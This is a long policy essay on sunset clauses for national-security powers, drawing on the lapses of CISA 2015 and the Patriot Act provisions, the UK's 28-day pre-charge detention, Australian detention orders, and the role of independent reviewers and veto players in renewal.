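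The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a 43-day government shutdown. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned at the time that companies might share less information without the law's protections. The funding bill that ended the shutdown revived the law on 12 November, but only through 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After another gap of a few days, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date. That helped companies that had shared information during the gaps, though they could not have counted on it at the time.

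A stopgap funding bill kept the law from lapsing again on 30 September 2026 by moving its expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Its future after that is uncertain. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

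Paul is again the main obstacle, now as chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law. He wants any long extension to come with a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Lauenroth considers this kind of bargaining power a benefit of sunset clauses, but Paul's demand concerns conduct that the expiring law does not govern. The Trump administration and many members of both parties want the law renewed without conditions.

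The practical harm from the short lapses seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining in. Such a loss is easy to miss because nobody records which companies would otherwise have started sharing.

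### Reducing accidental lapses

Congress may fail to restore a good law after it expires. CFATS had almost unanimous support in the House and has still been gone for more than three years. Guaranteeing a vote is a better remedy than relying on Congress to pass the law again. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, each house must take up the government's motion on the next sitting day and debate it without interruption until members are ready to vote. A similar rule would have required the Senate to decide on CFATS before leaving for the summer, and Paul could have argued against the program but not stopped the vote.

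The rule needs some means of enforcement. The National Emergencies Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but nothing happens if they don't, and they have mostly ignored the requirement.

A guaranteed vote makes a power more likely to survive. Suppose a renewal bill has a 90% chance of reaching a vote in time and a 95% chance of passing if it does. Then r is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the power has a 46% chance of surviving five annual renewals. If the vote is certain to happen, r rises to 0.95 and the chance of survival to 77%. More than half of the expiries in the first case would have been scheduling accidents, which are as likely to end a useful power as a harmful one.

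Legislatures can also choose a better date. CISA 2015 and the Defense Production Act both came to expire at the end of the federal budget year, when Congress is often fighting over a funding bill. Congress could conveniently extend them in that bill, but they lapsed when it failed. A spring deadline would force members to deal with each law separately, although they could still postpone the decision with a short extension.

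Finally, a law can include a weaker set of rules that takes over if the main power expires. CFATS had no such fallback. With one, the compulsory inspections could have ended while plants kept the option of having workers vetted. For information sharing, lawmakers could put an end date on the government's powers but make the companies' legal protections permanent, since companies need to rely on those protections when they plan ahead.

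A fallback has to be too weak to be a close substitute for the old power. This would be especially difficult for AI, because the cap on training that some people want for protection is also the power that others fear. One option would be to let the cap expire but keep a duty to report large training runs. Officials would still have some warning of danger, but they would need a new vote to forbid anything.

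## Narrow powers and powers seen to be little used

A deadline helps a power's opponents, but they still have to outvote or outlast the people who want to keep it. A power to demand any company's records is useful to investigators all over a country, while only a few of them would need a power to wiretap foreign terrorists who belong to no known group, perhaps once in a decade. The wiretap power therefore has fewer officials to defend it when it comes up for renewal, and they have less evidence of its use to cite. If it expires, it is hard to tell whether the cause was too few defenders or too little recorded use, so it makes sense to examine narrow scope and visibly low use together.

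Narrow powers are not always the ones used least. A power to search luggage at one airport is narrow, but officers might use it thousands of times a day, while investigators may rarely use a power that covers almost anything.

### The Patriot Act's remaining deadlines

Sixteen provisions of the USA Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress passed a renewal law in March 2006 that made 14 of them permanent. The vote was 251 to 174 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The law extended the other two, sections 206 and 215, to the end of 2009, along with a power Congress had added in 2004. All three amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes. In *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, Liu (2021) counts them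 among the most controversial changes to that law.

| Power | What it allowed | What the law allows without it |
|---|---|---|
| Business records (section 215) | A court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation | Orders only to transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, with specific facts suggesting that the person is a foreign power or its agent |
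| Roving wiretaps (section 206) | A wiretap order that follows a target who changes phones, and binds companies it does not name | Orders that bind only the companies they name |
| "Lone wolf" (2004) | Surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism, without proof of a link to any group or government | Surveillance only with evidence of such a link |

The lone wolf power came from one investigation. In August 2001, FBI agents detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning an attack with airliners. The bureau thought it had too little evidence linking him to a foreign group to get an order to search his laptop. Critics argued that the rules at the time already allowed the search.

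None of the three powers was easy to end at first. Liu lists eight extensions between 2005 and 2019, some for only a few months. The Obama administration asked Congress to renew all three in 2009 (The Washington Times, 2009). The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, during a dispute over mass collection of phone records, but Congress revived them the next day with new limits.

The last deadline was 15 March 2020. On 11 March the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill to extend section 215. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2020), the bill would have extended it for three more years with modest reforms. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's leader, expected to lose a vote on taking up that bill without amendments. The Senate instead passed a 77-day extension without debate on 16 March, a day after the powers had expired. The House never took up the Senate's extension. Savage (2020) reported in *House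 Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* that members left Washington on 27 March after passing a $2 trillion coronavirus relief law.

In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16. President Trump threatened to veto it, and House leaders called off their vote. The House asked for a conference to settle the differences between the two versions, but nothing more happened.

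The three powers were still lapsed in April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) told Congress that the business records provision had reverted to its 1998 wording. Congress had specified the reversion in the sunset clause, which provided that on the expiry date the relevant sections would "read as they read on October 25, 2001", the day before the Patriot Act became law. Nobody had to negotiate a replacement for section 215, and supporters of the old power could not use the gap to write one.

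Congress also included a savings clause, which lets investigators keep using the three expired powers in cases that began before the deadline or that concern offenses from before it. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counts six business records orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. It identifies none under the narrower rules that now apply to new cases.

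Investigators evidently manage new cases with other tools. One is the national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge to demand certain phone, credit and financial records. The Justice Department's figures for 2025 add up to about 29,000 such requests. The FBI can use these letters to get some of the same records it could get under section 215, which would have made losing section 215 easier to bear. The letters existed long before section 215 lapsed, so Congress did not create them to replace it.

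### Separate deadlines

Separate deadlines help because they let lawmakers reject one power without losing others. Suppose a parliament has 100 members and two expiring powers, A and B. Forty members want both, 30 want only A, and 30 want neither. If one vote decides both powers, the 30 who want only A must accept B or lose A. If they care more about keeping A than ending B, they vote yes, and parliament renews both powers by 70 votes to 30. If each power has its own vote, parliament still renews A by 70 to 30 but rejects B by 60 to 40.

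The 2006 law had a similar effect. The 14 provisions it made permanent included rules that let criminal investigators and intelligence officers share what they learned, and few members of Congress wanted to lose those rules. If they had also been due to expire in March 2020, congressional leaders would probably have found time for a vote despite the pandemic. Because only three powers were at stake, both chambers could leave without renewing them.

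Congress separated the Patriot Act's powers by making most of them permanent, which was a heavy loss for the Act's opponents, so only two of the original 16 have lapsed for good. A legislature could instead give each power its own expiry date and make none permanent, though it would have to hold many more votes.

The three powers also probably didn't lapse because they were narrow. Section 215 was extremely broad, since almost any record is a "tangible thing". Congress had kept deadlines on the three powers because they were controversial, and controversy by itself makes a power more likely to end. The pandemic mattered too. GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set To Resume Debate On FISA* (2020) attributes the lapse to Congress's failure to act, partly because lawmakers were busy with coronavirus relief.

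Much of the 2020 dispute was about parts of FISA that were not expiring. Many Republicans were angry that the FBI had used them in its investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. One senator complained in the Congressional Record (2020) that officials had used the law to bully a presidential candidate, and supported an amendment to reform it. The renewal bill was the obvious place for such reforms. Roving wiretaps and the lone wolf power therefore lapsed during a dispute about other powers, much as a dispute over social media has held up the renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law. The narrowness of the expiring powers may have contributed indirectly, because members could hold up their renewal with few apparent consequences.

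FISA also lets the government treat a foreigner who is spreading weapons of mass destruction as the agent of a foreign power, without proving a link to one. This provision closely resembles the lone wolf power and is about as narrow, but Congress gave it no expiry date. Liu notes that it stayed in force when the lone wolf power lapsed. This is only one pair of provisions, but it suggests that narrow scope does little to end a power that has no deadline.

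### The phone-records program

The March 2020 lapse also ended a power that the government had already given up. From 2006 the government used section 215 orders to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered the numbers, dates, times and durations of calls, but not the conversations. The public learned of this in 2013 through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA).

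Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower power, limited to investigations of international terrorism. The NSA could start from a suspect's number and obtain records of the suspect's calls and the calls of everyone the suspect had been in contact with. The number of records still grew quickly. For example, if a suspect had phoned a taxi company, a single order could bring in the records of the company's other callers.

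The new program worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years' worth of data because phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive. The agency tried to fix the errors, but they recurred. By August 2019 it had suspended the program and deleted the records it had collected.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, found that the program cost more than $100 million over three years. The program produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and only one of those led it to open an investigation.

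Board members of different political backgrounds agreed that the results did not justify the cost. Two of them, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, wrote in the PCLOB report that a better-designed program without some of the 2015 law's restrictions might still succeed. So a poor record can also support an argument for a broader power.

The Trump administration wanted to keep the authority anyway. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, confirmed in August 2019 that the NSA had stopped using it, but asked Congress to renew it because adversaries' habits would "continue to evolve and adapt" (The Washington Times, 2019). The next month his acting successor called for a "clean and permanent" renewal of all the expiring powers, in a statement Jaffer quoted in Senate testimony.

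The administration had trouble defending this position. Roll Call's *Trump administration shows up to USA Freedom hearing without answers* (2019) reports that by a hearing that November, a Justice Department official had still not answered senators' letters about the powers. He said much of the delay came from working out a position, particularly on whether to renew the suspended program. But the administration had settled that question in August, and Lindsey Graham, the committee's Republican chairman, pointed out that it was now November.

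The House bill of March 2020 would have ended the unused phone-records authority but renewed the lone wolf power, which no investigator had ever used. The same members considered both powers under the same deadline. They most likely treated the two differently because the phone-records program had a visible price, a history of errors and an agency that no longer wanted to run it, while the lone wolf power cost nothing to keep and had never caused any embarrassment. If so, lawmakers respond more to evidence that a power has failed than to evidence that it is unused.

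The NSA had already closed the program when the authority for it expired. But Coats wanted the option of restarting it, which the agency would have had if the authority had remained in force. Because it lapsed, a future director would first have to persuade Congress.

### Twenty-eight days without charge

The clearest case of a little-used power that ended is the United Kingdom's power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge. Police normally have to charge or release a suspect within four days, but the limit for terrorism suspects had risen to 14 days by 2004. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for 90 days. The House of Commons refused by 322 votes to 291 and agreed to 28 days instead.

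Police needed a judge's permission to hold someone for more than 48 hours, and a judge could grant no more than seven days at a time. To extend detention beyond 14 days, prosecutors had to apply to a High Court judge.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Counter-Terrorism Policy and Human Rights (Twelfth Report)* (2008) explains that the 28-day limit would fall back to 14 days after a year unless Parliament approved an order to renew it. The power took effect in July 2006, and Parliament renewed it for a year at a time in 2007, 2008 and 2009.

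Police held 11 people for more than 14 days: ten in 2006, one in 2007 and none from 2008 to 2010. Nine of the ten in 2006 were suspects in a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. The Home Office's *Review of Counter-Terrorism and Security Powers* (2011) reports that six of the 11 spent 27 or 28 days in custody, and that prosecutors charged three of those six and released the other three. By July 2010, a court had convicted two of the three who were charged, according to the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard as *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (2010).

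Even these few cases were contested. David Davis, a Conservative member of parliament, and the civil liberties group Liberty argued that prosecutors had enough evidence to charge two of the suspects on the third and twelfth days. If they were right, police had needed the longer limit in even fewer cases. The prosecution service disagreed, saying that its case had depended on piecing together many items of evidence, work that continued until the day of charge.

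A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010, promising to reverse what it saw as an erosion of civil liberties. In July it asked Parliament to renew the power for only six months, while the Home Office reviewed it along with other counter-terrorism powers. Lord Macdonald, a former head of the prosecution service, oversaw the review from outside the government and had access to its papers.

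The review considered several ways to manage without a 28-day limit:

- Ministers could cut the limit to 21 days. The Home Office thought this would satisfy neither side.
- Courts could release suspects after 14 days under strict bail conditions for another 14. This would have been a close substitute for detention, though a milder one.
- Ministers could keep a power to restore 28 days immediately by order, with or without a later vote in Parliament.
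- Parliament could pass an emergency law if it ever needed a longer limit.

The Home Office chose the last of these. It recommended letting the 28-day order lapse, repealing the power to renew it, and drafting an emergency bill to be discussed with the opposition but not introduced in Parliament until needed. On 20 January 2011 the immigration minister, Damian Green, told the Commons that the government would not seek an extension (Hansard, 2011). The order expired at the end of 24 January, two days before the government published the review.

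A committee of both houses called the plan for a standby law "unsatisfactory and unreliable", as UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011) reports. One problem was that members would probably have to debate a longer detention limit while police were holding the suspects it was meant for, and anything members said could prejudice a later trial. Another was that Parliament can't pass a law while it is dissolved for an election.

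The government dealt with the second problem in the autumn by proposing the urgent order-making power that Hansard's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011) describes. According to the official notes on *Section 58* of the resulting Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the home secretary can restore the 28-day maximum by order only for urgent reasons, and only while Parliament is dissolved or before the new Parliament's first Queen's Speech. At any other time the government needs a new statute. The 2012 Act also made the 14-day limit permanent.

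This counts as a lasting lapse, because police cannot now hold anyone for 28 days without a further decision by ministers or Parliament. The standby law probably made it easier for the government to let the power expire. Supporters of 28 days had argued that a plot might someday be too complex to investigate in 14. Ministers could accept that argument and still end the power, since they had a way to restore it.

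Low use does not explain why the power ended when it did. No one had been held for more than 14 days since July 2007, yet Parliament renewed the power in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The Labour government even tried to raise the limit to 42 days in 2008. Its bill passed the Commons by nine votes, and ministers dropped the proposal only after the House of Lords rejected it by a large majority. Use was much the same in 2009 and 2011, but by 2011 a coalition had replaced the Labour government. Low use gave the coalition a respectable reason to end a power that both its parties already disliked, and it let ministers tell anxious voters that police would lose little in practice.

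The same review dealt with a power that police used heavily. Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let officers in an authorized area stop and search anyone without suspicion. Searches rose from about 42,000 in 2006–07 to more than 250,000 in 2008–09, and none in Great Britain led to a terrorism conviction. The European Court of Human Rights ruled the power unlawful because it was too broad and had too few safeguards. The Home Office recommended replacing it with a much narrower version, which police could use only if a senior officer reasonably suspected that an act of terrorism would take place.

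Heavy use made section 44 a political problem, because so many people had experienced it and complained. It also led police to rely on the power, and the Home Office accepted their argument that they would sometimes need to search without suspicion. Ministers gave up long detention, apart from the reserve, but only narrowed the search power. This fits the idea that low use helps to end a power, but the two powers differed in many other ways. For example, a court ruling required changes to section 44, while long detention had an expiry date.

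But a power can affect very few people and still seem indispensable. Control orders restricted only about fifty terrorism suspects in six years. The review recommended ending them too, but Parliament replaced them with the similar TPIMs. Officials considered a few of these suspects too dangerous to leave alone, even though prosecutors could not charge them.

### What low use can prove

Both sides in the British debate used the same 11 detentions as evidence. Opponents said that police rarely needed the power, while supporters said that police had used an exceptional power responsibly and that the safeguards were working. If police had held hundreds of people, supporters could have called the power essential and opponents could have called it abused. Usage figures alone can't settle such an argument, because one also has to know how often police should have needed the power and what would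 have happened without it.

The argument from readiness is harder to answer. A power, like a fire extinguisher, may be worth keeping even if nobody has used it for ten years. The rarer the emergency its supporters have in mind, the less a period without use should count against it. If plots that need more than 14 days of detention arise at random, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in three and a half years is e^(−3.5/5), or about 50%. The British record from July 2007 to January 2011 was therefore compatible with a real need once every five years.

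The American lone wolf power was tested for much longer. Congress created it in December 2004, and The Washington Times (2019) reported that it was still unused in November 2019. If investigators had needed it once every five years on average, the chance of no use in 15 years would have been e^(−3), or about 5%. But if its supporters expected to need it only once every fifty years, the chance would have been about 74%, and 15 years without use would have been very weak evidence against their view.

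Supporters of a little-used power can always say it is meant for a rarer emergency, and no record of disuse could then prove them wrong. When they propose a power, they should at least say how often they expect officials to need it. Lawmakers could then compare that estimate with the figures on actual use at the first renewal.

The readiness argument also holds only if keeping a power in reserve takes little money and does little harm. The phone-records program clearly failed the first condition, since it cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Critics of the 28-day limit told the Home Office that it damaged relations with Muslim communities, and it could do so even in years when police held nobody for that long. An unused power may also be dangerous to keep, since a later government can use it much more aggressively than the people who created it intended.

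Secrecy can keep the public from learning how agencies use a power. Emptywheel's *On Patriots and Justice What We Don't Know* (2009) quotes Senator Russ Feingold's complaint that year that critical facts about how officials were using the Patriot Act had not reached the public. The Justice Department had just disclosed that nobody had used the lone wolf power in the nearly five years since its creation, but not that the NSA was using section 215 to collect phone records in bulk. Congress renewed all three powers in 2010 and twice in 2011, and the public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013. Until each disclosure, voters could not object to the bulk collection or cite the lone wolf power's disuse as an argument against it.

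Published figures may also measure the wrong thing. The number of business records orders fell from six in 2023 to three in 2025. Over the same period, the number of separate phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers collected under them rose almost fiftyfold, from 5,421 to 268,369 by the ODNI report's estimate. Most of these identifiers belong to people who had only been in contact with a target. A useful report would count the people affected as well as the orders.

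Even an accurate figure is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. According to the Cato Institute, the FBI's director testified in 2009 that agents had used roving wiretaps 147 times. That is about 18 a year in a country of 300 million people, which seems very low. Kris, then a senior Justice Department official, told senators that the power was important in "a small but significant subset" of surveillance orders. He may have been right, since a suspect who keeps changing phones is probably trying to hide something. The power would have looked unimportant compared with all police wiretaps, but important compared with investigations of trained foreign spies.

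Officials can also change the usage figures by choosing when to use a power. In the thirty-day detention example, suppose police have held nobody beyond the ordinary limit for a year, then hold two suspects a day past it a few months before the deadline. Because the usual figure is zero, two cases are enough for the government to tell Parliament that police have started to need the power, and nobody outside the investigation can easily show that the extra days were unnecessary. An agency might also do the opposite and use a controversial power sparingly until lawmakers have renewed it.

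The British detention figures and the lone wolf figures show no increase of this kind, since both stayed at zero through several renewals. British police would have found it difficult to inflate their figures, because a High Court judge had to approve each detention beyond 14 days. Officials in both countries also had little reason to try, because the powers were renewed repeatedly without being used.

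Other countries' records are just as mixed. Australian parliaments have renewed counter-terrorism powers that police had never used, while two little-used Canadian powers lapsed in 2007. Still, a heavily used power is easier to defend. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and no one could have made a similar claim for the lone wolf power.

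Outsiders have difficulty checking such claims, because the agency that wants the power also counts its uses and decides which successes to reveal. A legislature that wants usage figures to influence its vote needs someone outside the agency to examine the files.

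## Independent reviewers

Suppose the law on thirty-day detention also creates an independent reviewer with access to secret police files. In June 2031, six months before the power expires, she reports that police have held nine people beyond the ordinary limit and could have charged or released all nine without the extra time. Members of parliament could not have learned this on their own. A member who votes against renewal can also cite the report to defend that vote if terrorists strike the following year.

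If police choose which files the independent reviewer reads, she may see only their best cases. If she reports in January 2032, parliament will already have voted. If the government can keep her report secret, opponents of the power can't quote it. If a minister can dismiss her, people will wonder whether a favorable report is honest. Ministers may also ignore her findings unless they have to answer them before the vote.

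A reviewer can therefore affect a renewal only if they have access to records, secure tenure and a reporting date well before the deadline, and if their report is published and the government must reply to it. Canada's compulsory inquiry began after the emergency had ended, which was too late to affect a renewal.

### Three standing reviewers

The United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor are each a single person, usually a senior lawyer. The American PCLOB, which examined the NSA's failed phone-records program, is supposed to have five members, no more than three of them from one party.

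| | United Kingdom | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees secret records in practice, but cannot compel anyone to produce them | Can summon witnesses and demand documents | Has a legal right to executive-branch records |
| Timing | Reports regularly; ministers must consult the reviewer before extending the TPIM powers | Must review some powers before they expire | Mostly chooses its own subjects and dates |
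| Publication | Home secretary must present reports to Parliament | Government must present reports to parliament, without secret material | Publishes as much as secrecy allows |
| Tenure | Fixed term; home secretary appoints | Fixed term; government appoints | Six-year terms, but the president removed three members in 2025 |
| Government's reply | Customary | Sometimes years late | No deadline |

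*TPIMs in 2012 (March 2013)* (2013), by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, made eight recommendations, and the government responded just two months later. One recommendation was to look into publishing a regular, authoritative account of the terrorist threat, which would give members of Parliament a better basis for deciding whether such powers are still needed.

A prompt answer doesn't always lead to a change. Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, complained for years that police overused their section 44 power to search people without suspicion. Ministers kept the power until 2010, when the European Court of Human Rights cited his reports in ruling against it. His evidence had more effect on judges, who could require a change, than on the ministers he advised.

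Australia's monitor has stronger legal powers, but a government can leave the post empty. Bret Walker, the first monitor, finished his term in April 2014. The government, which had been trying to abolish the office, did not replace him until December. In the meantime, parliament extended several powers that Walker had wanted repealed.

On paper, the American board's members have the most secure positions. But the law that created the board does not specify when a president may dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican and one already vacant seat. A federal district court ruled the firings unlawful, and the government appealed. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the appeals court was still waiting in April 2026 for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of independent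 agencies.

The board reported on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023, before the firings, and in 2026, after them. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. Eric Tucker of the Associated Press wrote that in September 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended requiring officials to get a court's approval before reading Americans' communications. The Biden administration opposed the idea. When Congress renewed the power in April 2024, a similar requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The 2023 report may have won votes for this reform, but even the board's majority had not asked Congress to let Section 702 expire.

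PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out on 2 April 2026, 18 days before the power was due to expire. It is a staff report and lists a single board member, Beth Williams. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) cites the report's finding that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from Section 702.

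In *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a writer for The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, thought the report made "a strong case" for renewal. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups doubted its validity, and the Cato Institute called it a "solo publication". Section 702 still lapsed later that year.

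The 63% figure may well be accurate, but it measures how often the information appeared in the brief, and analysts might have learned some of it in other ways. It also has little bearing on whether officials should need a court's approval to read Americans' messages, which was the main dispute in 2023.

A favorable report is stronger evidence when the reviewer was likely to criticize a power that deserved it. Suppose half of the powers up for renewal are still needed, and a reviewer with secure tenure endorses 90% of those and 30% of the others. Her endorsement raises the chance that a power is needed from 50% to 75%. If a reviewer who could lose his job over an unwelcome report endorses 95% of the needed powers and 85% of the others, his endorsement raises the chance only to about 53%, although the public might not be able to tell the two reports apart. The 2025 firings therefore weakened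 the next report as evidence, even if its staff wrote what they believed.

### Australia's preventative detention orders

Australia's preventative detention orders have survived disuse and a monitor's call for repeal. They let the federal police hold someone for up to 48 hours to prevent a terrorist act that could happen within 14 days or to preserve evidence after an attack. Parliament created the orders after the 2005 London bombings and gave them a ten-year sunset clause, according to Ferris (2023) in *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of parliament.

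By 2020, the federal police had never used a federal detention order. Counter-terrorism teams had used similar state powers four times, in 2014 and 2015. State laws allow up to 14 days of detention, and police may not question someone they hold under a federal order, so they probably had better options than using one whenever a case came up.

In December 2012, Walker recommended repealing the orders. A separate review for the federal and state governments made the same recommendation in May 2013. Parliament has extended the orders at least five times since.

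| Year of extension | New expiry date | What reviewers had advised |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7 September 2018 | Walker and the federal–state review: repeal |
| 2018 | 7 September 2021 | A later monitor and parliament's intelligence committee: keep |
| 2021 | 7 December 2022 | The committee had not finished a new review |
| 2022 | 7 December 2023 | The committee: keep until December 2025 |
| 2023 | 7 December 2026 | The committee supported the extension |

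In 2014 the government pointed to the growing threat from Iraq and Syria and asked for ten more years. The intelligence committee recommended a shorter extension so that it and a new monitor could review the powers first. That monitor, James Renwick, recommended in September 2017 that parliament keep the orders with some amendments. Australia had raised its official terrorism threat level since Walker's report, so a reviewer could reasonably have disagreed with Walker.

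The reviews then became a reason to put off the decision. The committee was supposed to review the powers again by 7 January 2021 but did not report until 18 October, six weeks after the powers had been due to expire. Parliament extended them without waiting for the report.

In 2022 the government asked for another 12 months, and a Senate committee complained that the government had offered no justification. The attorney-general answered that the government needed time to consult on and carry out its response to the 2021 review. When ministers asked for three more years in August 2023, they still had not published that response.

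Each of these bills also extended control orders, which restrict where a suspect may go and whom he may contact. Police did use control orders, and managed ten people under them between 2019 and 2020. Members who valued these orders therefore had a reason to accept the unused detention power too. The same was true of the Patriot Act provisions that Congress renewed together in 2006.

The detention orders are due to expire on 7 December 2026, but they will probably continue until December 2029. On 12 August, eight months after an attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi killed 15 people, the government introduced a bill to extend them. Wallace (2026), deputy chair of the intelligence committee, spoke for the opposition in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*. He told parliament that such powers can be "mistaken for administrative housekeeping until an agency needs them" and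 must not lapse.

The committee had less than two months to examine the bill. Leeser (2026), another opposition member, accused the government in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* of creating "false urgency" by waiting so long. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of "Fascist-Ready" Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government had passed another counter-terrorism bill, very probably this one.

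The same bill covered a power to keep terrorist offenders in prison after they have served their sentences. In March 2023, Grant Donaldson, then the monitor, had recommended abolishing that power. The government published its reply more than three years later, on the day it introduced the bill.

### A detention power that ended

Walker's 2012 report also criticized a detention power held by ASIO, Australia's domestic security service. Under a 2003 law, ASIO could seek a warrant to question someone about terrorism and hold that person for up to seven days. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) notes that ASIO had never asked to detain anyone. Walker found no real or hypothetical case that required detention, though he thought compulsory questioning was useful and should stay.

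In 2014, parliament extended both powers to 2018 and ordered two more reviews, first by Walker's successor and then by the intelligence committee. Blackbourn and McGarrity called this "forum shopping". They expected the reviews to conflict, which would let parliament follow whichever suited the major parties.

Repeated reviews make at least one favorable review more likely. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of endorsing a weak power, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one endorses it is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Real reviewers read one another's reports, so the effect is probably smaller. A government may also have a good reason to ask for another review, such as a change in the threat.

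Blackbourn and McGarrity's prediction came true for preventative detention orders, where Renwick disagreed with Walker. But the later reviews agreed with Walker about ASIO's detention power. Parliament repealed it in 2020, eight years after Walker's report. ASIO lost little, since it kept compulsory questioning, the part of the scheme it had used. The same law also lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 and let police apprehend people to bring them in for questioning.

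Neither detention power had been used, and the same monitor had criticized both, but only one ended. The reviewers' agreement may explain the difference, but so may the new questioning powers that ASIO received in the same law.

A favorable review can also threaten the sunset clause. Parliament of Australia's *Tackling terrorism* records that in February 2026 the intelligence committee was satisfied with how ASIO's questioning powers were working and recommended making them permanent. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* reports that the government dropped that plan in June because of public and parliamentary opposition, and accepted a new three-year limit.

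Germany's record is similar. Its anti-terrorism law of 2002 set a five-year limit on new intelligence powers and required an evaluation before they expired. The Interior Ministry carried out the first evaluation itself, and outside experts took part in later ones. Parliament extended the powers in 2007, 2011 and 2015, and made them permanent in 2020. It dropped only a few little-used powers, in 2011, such as one to demand information from postal companies.

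### How much reviewers contribute

The best evidence that a review can help end a power comes from the NSA's original phone-records program. In January 2014 a majority of PCLOB concluded that section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. The board could not find one investigation of a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference. Congress banned bulk collection in June 2015. The board had given members good reasons to do so, but the program was already under pressure from other sources. Snowden's leak had prompted the board's review, and a federal appeals court had ruled the program illegal a month before Congress acted.

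Reviewers seem to have played a similar part in other cases. Lord Macdonald oversaw the review of 28-day detention for a British coalition that had already promised to restore civil liberties. Walker's criticism of ASIO's detention power succeeded once parliament could repeal the power with little loss to the agency. Reviews probably made these powers easier to end, and may have ended them sooner. No reviewer's report in these cases ended, by itself, a power that the government and its agencies were determined to keep.

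Reviewers can also make a power last longer by improving it. Australia's 2023 bill, for example, allowed only judges and certain former judges to approve preventative detention, as the intelligence committee had recommended. This helps anyone police might detain, but a power with better safeguards is also easier to defend at the next deadline. Most reviewers propose amendments far more often than repeal, so a government that adopts a few of them can present renewal as the result of careful scrutiny, which it sometimes will be. To tell, members can check whether the reviewer found the power necessary or only found that officials had used it properly.

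A stricter law could forbid any extension until the reviewer has reported and the government has replied in public. Under such a rule, Australia's detention orders would have expired on 7 September 2021 unless the committee had finished its work sooner. But a late report could then end a useful power by accident. A government could also let a power it no longer wanted expire by withholding its reply, without having to defend that choice in a vote.

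## Divided government and other obstacles to renewal

A reviewer can advise lawmakers to end a power, but only a veto player, someone whose agreement is required for renewal, can block its renewal. A power with more veto players should be harder to keep, especially if they disagree with one another.

If k veto players must each approve a renewal, and each does so independently with probability q, the renewal passes with probability q^k. Two chambers that each approve 90% of renewals would pass 0.9^2, or 81%. Over five annual deadlines, a power would have a 35% chance of surviving if it needed approval from both chambers, compared with 59% if it needed approval from only one.

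Party discipline can cancel this effect. If one party has a majority in both chambers and its members vote as their leaders tell them, the leaders make a single decision for both chambers. The renewal then passes 90% of the time, as if there were only one chamber. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who popularized the term "veto player", therefore does not count a body as a separate veto player if its preferences match those of another. He does count each party in a coalition government, even where the constitution never mentions parties, because the coalition usually needs all of them to pass a law.

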